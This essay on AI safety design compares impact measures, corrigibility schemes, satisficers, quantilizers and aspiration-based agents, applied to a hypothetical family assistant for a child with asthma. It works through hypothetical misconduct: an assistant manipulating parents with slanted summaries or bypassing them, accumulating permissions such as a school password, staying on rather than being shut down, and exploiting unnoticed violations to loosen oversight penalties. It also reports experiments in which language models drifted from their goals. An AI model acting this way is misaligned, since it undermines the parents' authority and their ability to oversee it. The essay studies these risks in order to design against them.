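The family's assistant could be in either position. If the parents asked it to keep track of asthma checkups, the natural default is to remind them, and failing to do so counts as harm when a missed checkup leads to an attack. If they never asked, it is more like the bystander. If a designer always uses inaction as the default, the assistant can neglect the jobs it was given without that counting as harm.

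A serious-harm trigger depends on what is happening to the child, whoever causes it, while an impact measure depends on what the assistant would change. The two can therefore give different results for a rescue. Suppose the girl has an asthma attack at night and would spend months in the hospital without quick treatment. If the assistant did nothing, the three auxiliary scores would fall to 6, 1 and 1, because a girl in the hospital can't go to clubs. Calling an ambulance would keep them at 10, 8 and 5. The difference is 15 points, or 188% of the total of 8 for doing nothing, so the rescue counts as a far bigger impact than signing authority.

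At a weight of 100, the penalty is 188 points. The assistant would still carry out a rescue worth 1,000 points, but not help worth 150 points that made as much difference. A penalty that counts gains can therefore discourage rescues. Relative reachability doesn't penalize the rescue, because the rescue preserves options and takes none away. It ignores gains, so it doesn't penalize signing authority either, which lets the assistant accumulate permissions.

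Armstrong and Levinstein face the same difficulty in their example of an asteroid heading for Earth, which a low-impact AI would not deflect. They propose having two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser, with each acting as if the other were switched off. This fails if either AI can tell that the other is running, so it isn't much use for an assistant that has to talk to an ambulance dispatcher.

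### Impact limits for language models

Grid worlds have few possible situations, so a computer can work out what an agent could achieve from each. Nobody can do this for a family. Two recent papers try to adapt the idea to language-model assistants.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. Several overseers rate each possible act and also rate a safe default. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these ratings, so the overseers don't have to agree on what would be best. The weight adjusts itself:

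new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a clear violation and 0 after a clean step, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment.

The test used text adventure games that come with labels for unethical acts such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, monitored matters such as honesty and autonomy. The table shows the results for one game.

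| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest act | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower the reward, but stricter targets did. This is encouraging for a household, where one overseer could represent the parents' authority.

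But the target limits only the long-run average rate of violations. If the assistant makes one significant decision a day, a 5% target permits about eighteen violations a year, and one of them could be the enrollment form. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also relies on somebody noticing the violations. With their settings of η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each step with no observed violation lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen such steps cancel the increase. If nobody notices that a summary is slanted, that step also lowers the weight and gives the assistant more freedom.

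Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a stricter approach to designing a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can justify violating a higher goal. The impact measure is a form of AUP based on the agent's beliefs about the world, since the agent can't see everything.

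If the girl's welfare ranked fifth among the assistant's goals, as it would in Nayebi's design, no improvement in it could justify taking signing authority. But no rescue could justify acting without approval either. The top goal rewards the assistant for waiting until a human agrees, so if the parents want to wait until morning, the assistant waits. The design protects parents far more than a serious-harm trigger does, but it does not protect the girl from her parents' mistakes.

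Nayebi also adds a "control meter" to track gradual loss of control. Much like the running total, it rises with each act by an amount the designer sets in advance. If each suggestion adds 0.02, fifty of them fill the meter. However, Nayebi's definition forbids any act that is expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. Any positive value for suggestions therefore rules out even the first one, while a value of zero means the meter never registers them, however many there are. A rule that allowed a limited total increase would suit a family better than a strict ban.

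Nayebi's paper contains proofs but no experiments. Nayebi proposes measuring impact by distances inside the language model, and says these signals work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words). Agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data, and a family assistant runs even longer, for years.

### Using a trigger and an impact measure together

Unlike an impact measure, a serious-harm trigger takes no account of how much the assistant changes. It isn't a good substitute for one, because it doesn't restrict watching or persuading, and it doesn't limit the assistant's impact once it fires. An impact measure can't replace the trigger either, because it gives the assistant no reason to help a child in danger. The two work best together, and the choice of baseline for the impact measure offers a way to combine them.

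While the trigger is off, the designer could compare each act with a baseline of doing what the family asked. When the trigger fires, the baseline would change to calling for help. In the asthma example, calling the ambulance then carries no penalty, while standing by carries a penalty of 15 points out of 23, or 65%. Enrolling the girl at a school with a full-time nurse still counts as a large change, so the assistant has a reason to choose the least intrusive act that works, as Diekema's conditions require.

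The penalty also makes false alarms less attractive, though perhaps not by enough. In the earlier example, the assistant gained 75 points from a false alarm that gave it ten years of control over family decisions. If that control counts as the same 43% change as signing authority, a penalty weight of 100 reduces the gain by 43 points, to about 32. The weight would have to exceed about 172 to remove the gain entirely. If the assistant's powers expire after a year, there is no gain at any weight.

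## Comparison with mild optimization

An impact measure penalizes large changes, but the assistant still looks for the best score it can get after the penalty. Under mild optimization, the assistant pursues a goal without pushing for the highest possible score, which designers hope will reduce the damage to whatever the score leaves out.

### Accepting what is good enough

The simplest design is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that reaches a set level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a satisficer that takes the first action it finds above the level. The satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli picks at random among all the options that reach the level.

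In the school decision, the assistant has four options. We assume that the parents keep the girl where she is if it says nothing.

| What the assistant does | Girl's expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 60 |
| Gives an even-handed summary | 63.2 |
| Gives a slanted summary | 67.2 |
| Sends the enrollment form itself | 68 |

A maximizer sends the form. If a satisficer's level is 60, all four options pass, and a satisficer that considers saying nothing first will choose that. If the level is 63, the honest summary, the slanted summary and the form all pass, so a satisficer that picks at random among them is honest only one time in three. At 65, the honest summary no longer passes, so the assistant has to steer the parents with the slanted summary or bypass them with the form.

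If the target is set at 70, no action meets it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule for learning which of several actions gives a high enough reward, and finds that the learner never settles on one if the required level is too high. Similarly, if a parent set an ambitious target, the assistant could keep trying new things, much as a maximizer would.

### Why a cap alone fails

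A designer might prefer to cap the score. Suppose the assistant gets 1 if the girl's welfare is at least 60 at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. Improvements beyond 60 then add nothing, but the assistant still maximizes its expected score. If the chance of reaching 60 is 98% and a bedroom camera would raise it to 99%, the camera adds 0.01 to the expected score, and the score has no penalty for installing it. A second device that raised the chance to 99.5% would add another 0.005.

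*Satisficers want to become maximisers* draws the same contrast with paper clips. A maximizer with a bounded score keeps recounting the paper clips it already has, while a satisficer with a target of nine meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A satisficer that accepted a 98% chance would leave the camera off.

A capped assistant also has a reason to build up a safety margin. Suppose the girl is at 62, with a one-in-ten chance of a bad year that would take off 5 points. Controlling her diet, bedtime and friends would add 3.3 points, enough to keep her above 60 even in a bad year. Any one of these alone would leave the assistant's chance of success at 90%, but all three together would raise it to 100%.

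The cap does make a small penalty more effective. Subtracting 0.02 points for each new device would be enough to stop the capped assistant from adding the camera, whereas the uncapped assistant valued its bedroom camera at 4 points.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a different weakness of satisficing. Nothing in a satisficer's goal rules out running a maximizer, provided the expected result is good enough. A satisficing assistant might hand the girl's timetable to a scheduling program that tries to fill every free hour.

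### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the motivation: an agent told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash because its score doesn't count crashes. A quantilizer chooses as follows:

1. It starts from a trusted source, such as a record of what good human carers do in a given situation and how often they do it.
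2. It ranks those acts by its own score.
3. It keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with the acts that are more common in the source more likely to come up.

If q is 1, the agent simply imitates the source. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer that is restricted to things the source sometimes does. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the main guarantee:

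Chance that the quantilizer does an act ≤ (chance that the source does it) / q

This limit holds because the top fraction contains a share q of the source's conduct, so choosing only from that fraction multiplies the probability of each act in it by 1/q. The same limit applies to any group of acts, so nobody has to tell the assistant which acts are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten.

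If 1 in 10,000 acts of good carers is coercive and q is 0.1, at most 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's acts is coercive. At 100 acts a day, this limit still allows one coercive act every ten days on average. The assistant will be near the limit if coercive acts usually rank in the top tenth. That is plausible under the welfare mandate, since the top-ranked of the four options above was sending the form.

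Repetition causes more trouble if the harm takes several steps. If a campaign consists of five independent acts, each of which a good carer would do 1 time in 100, a carer does all five about once in ten billion tries. An assistant that quantilizes each act separately can do each one up to 1 time in 10, and so all five up to once in 100,000. If it instead picks a whole plan from the top tenth of carers' plans, the limit is once in a billion. Influence creep consists of many small steps, so a designer should quantilize over long plans. But this requires records of many carers over months or years, and nobody seems to have them.

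### Choosing q

Carey splits an agent's true performance into the score it observes and a hidden part that the score omits. If the hidden part is never positive and the source's acts have an average hidden loss of k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. In this invented example, carers' acts harm the parents by an average of 0.01 points each in ways the welfare score doesn't count.

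| q | Average welfare gain per act | Hidden loss, at worst | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

The best guarantee here is at q = 0.1, but a designer who sees only the welfare gains would think 0.01 was better. *Embedded Agency* warns about this risk, that lowering q seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly.

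The guarantee is also weaker if acts can be much better than the score indicates. A carer might sit up half the night with a frightened child. If the score counts only the lost sleep, this act will never reach the top tenth, so the quantilizer will never choose it. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a game about driving a car up a hill. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball,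 so the theory did not predict well where quantilizers would help.

### Whose conduct to trust

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted sources are supposed to come from. For a household, good parents are the wrong source, though they are the obvious one because they know the child and rarely harm her. They sign school forms all the time, so an assistant that imitated them would treat signing forms as normal.

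The source should be people in the assistant's position, who help with a child and answer to her parents. Social workers are a poor choice because they mostly see families in trouble and use compulsion more often than a family would want. An experienced nanny seems about right. A nanny who thought the other school was better would probably say so, and would hardly ever enroll the girl there without asking her parents.

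But even good nannies sometimes give slanted summaries. If 1 in 20 of their summaries is slanted, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could slant up to half of its own. If 1 in 10 is slanted, it could slant all of them. A quantilizer protects the family only from acts that are rare among decent people, and much of influence creep consists of more common acts.

Nannies also don't have months of searchable footage, so somebody would have to guess what a good carer would do with it, because records of human carers don't show this.

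### Power-seeking without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli extend the power-seeking theorems to satisficers and quantilizers. In the earlier example, the assistant could end up switched off, running with the school password, or running without it, and each goal gave these outcomes the values 3, 1 and 0 in some order. A satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 1 picks at random between two of the three. In two of the six orders, being switched off is worth 0, so the assistant always stays on. In the other four, it stays on half the time, so no order makes it favor being switched off.

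On average, the agent stays on two times in three, the same rate as a random choice among three outcomes. As with the original theorems, the result depends on how many options involve staying on. Still, it shows that making an agent less ambitious doesn't by itself make it avoid power.

The quantilizer result assumes a source that does everything equally often, but the household design deliberately uses one that does some things more often than others. If only one good nanny in a hundred would ask for the school password in a given month, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 asks at most one month in ten. If it asks as often as that limit allows, it has about a 72% chance of asking at least once within a year, compared with about 11% for a human carer, and it probably keeps the password once it has it.

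*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its restraint to new agents it builds. Like the satisficer, it could set up a scheduling program without that restraint.

### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with an aspiration, a range in which the expected results should fall. An aspiration can cover several measures at once, and the agent never adds them up. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each.

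At each step, the agent first picks an act freely. If that act would push the expected total off target, the agent sometimes takes a different act that pushes the total the other way, with probabilities that keep the average in range. Dima and colleagues prove that this works for any achievable aspiration if the world is finite and the agent has a complete model of it. Nobody has such a model of a family, and the paper's experiments on learning one measure from experience are preliminary.

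For the household, the aspiration might be that the girl sleeps nine to eleven hours a night on average and that the chance of the assistant overriding her parents is at most 1% a year. Extra sleep would not justify exceeding that 1% limit. The limit is close to the minimum say over its own affairs that the family would have under London and Heidari's view. Dima and colleagues also show how to cap the chance of an undesirable event, so a designer could also limit the chance of serious harm to 1 in 1,000. If the assistant can't meet both limits, the parents have to decide which one to relax.

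The upper end of a target range removes the reward for pushing further, but an assistant can stay within the range on average while sometimes overshooting it. With a target of 60 to 64 for the girl's welfare, an honest summary fits at 63.2 and a slanted one overshoots at 67.2. However, slanting the summary half the time and otherwise saying nothing averages 63.6, which also fits. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing safer acts among the options that fit, such as those close to what people do in similar tasks. They advise against maximizing safety measures too, since that could bring back the problems they want to avoid.

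### What mildness costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicted that satisficers and quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they restrict all of an agent's planning, and didn't consider them worthwhile. Nobody had tested most such designs in frontier systems. The exception was training an agent on short stretches of work and rewarding steps that a trusted overseer approves of. A family assistant trained this way would get no reward for the later benefits of wearing down the father's objection to the bus.

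The forecast is probably less discouraging for a household than for a field like drug research. An assistant that improved the girl's school and diet but left smaller family decisions alone would give up very little. In an emergency, though, parents want the best response available, and one picked at random from the top tenth could be a poor substitute.

### Do language models keep to bounded goals?

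A parent might write the limit into the assistant's instructions, telling it to get the child about ten hours of sleep and then stop. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models follow instructions like this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple control tasks in text, with ten trials of 100 steps each. In one task, the model had to keep a number near a target while random events pushed it up and down, and both models mostly succeeded.

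When there were two such numbers, the models often did well at first and then started to push one of them ever higher, although the feedback showed that too much was bad. Sometimes they neglected the other number. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that the models usually didn't recover. The context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, was far from full, so running out of memory doesn't explain this. One of their hypotheses is that the models began to copy their own recent actions. In a related task with two goals that each brought diminishing returns, an explicit reminder to balance them helped a lot.

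These models were small and much less capable than those of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about a current assistant. The pattern is still relevant to testing one, because a trial that ended after the first few steps would have missed the problem.

Later work suggests that newer models keep their goals better but can still drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. A family assistant could face the same situation whenever its maker upgraded the model and kept the old conversation. The hedge fund's goal had no upper limit, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can stop once it has achieved enough.

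*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, identifies another cause of drift. Many systems compress the earlier part of a conversation to save space, which can silently erase some of it. An instruction that the mother typed in January might be gone by May. Enforcing the limit outside the conversation would be safer, for instance by capping how much of anything the assistant can order.

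### A trigger that knows when to stop

The serious-harm trigger and the mild designs limit different things.

| Design | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-harm trigger (permission version) | When the assistant may override the parents | Watching and persuading at any time |
| Satisficing | When the assistant stops looking for improvements | Any act that reaches the level |
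| Capped score | How much improvement counts | Endless checking and safety margins |
| Quantilizer | How unusual an act may be | Frequent use of common kinds of influence |
| Aspiration | The range of expected results | Any mix of acts with the right average |

One form of trigger is itself a satisficer. It requires the assistant to act when the girl's expected welfare falls below a line, such as 30, and to stop once it is back above. The line could be set at Saunders's level of good-enough parenting. This trigger gives the assistant a goal, which the permission version does not, but the goal can be fully met, unlike the goal of making harm as unlikely as possible. At 60, the girl is far above the line, so an assistant with no other goal has no reason to influence her school, diet or bedtime.

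Once the child's welfare falls below the line, the trigger doesn't limit how the assistant helps. Suppose a winter of bad asthma lowers her welfare to 28. Reminding her parents about the inhaler would raise it to 31, canceling visits to her grandfather to 33, and moving her to a school with a nurse to 36. A maximizer would do all three. A satisficer would need to do only one, but it could choose any of them. The designer can fix this by making the assistant consider its options from least to most intrusive and take the first that brings her back above the line, which here is the reminder. Making the assistant a quantilizer could also limit it to the kinds of help that good carers give in such a winter.

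The instruction also has to specify how sure the assistant must be. If the assistant interprets "keep her above 30" as "make it as likely as possible that she stays above 30", it is maximizing a capped score, and the bedroom camera becomes worthwhile again. A satisficer could accept a 98% chance and stop there.

Like any harm trigger, this one requires the assistant to keep checking on the child, and the line sets no limit on how closely. A girl at 60 could probably go months between checks, but one at 31 might need a check every day, so the families nearest the line would have the least privacy.
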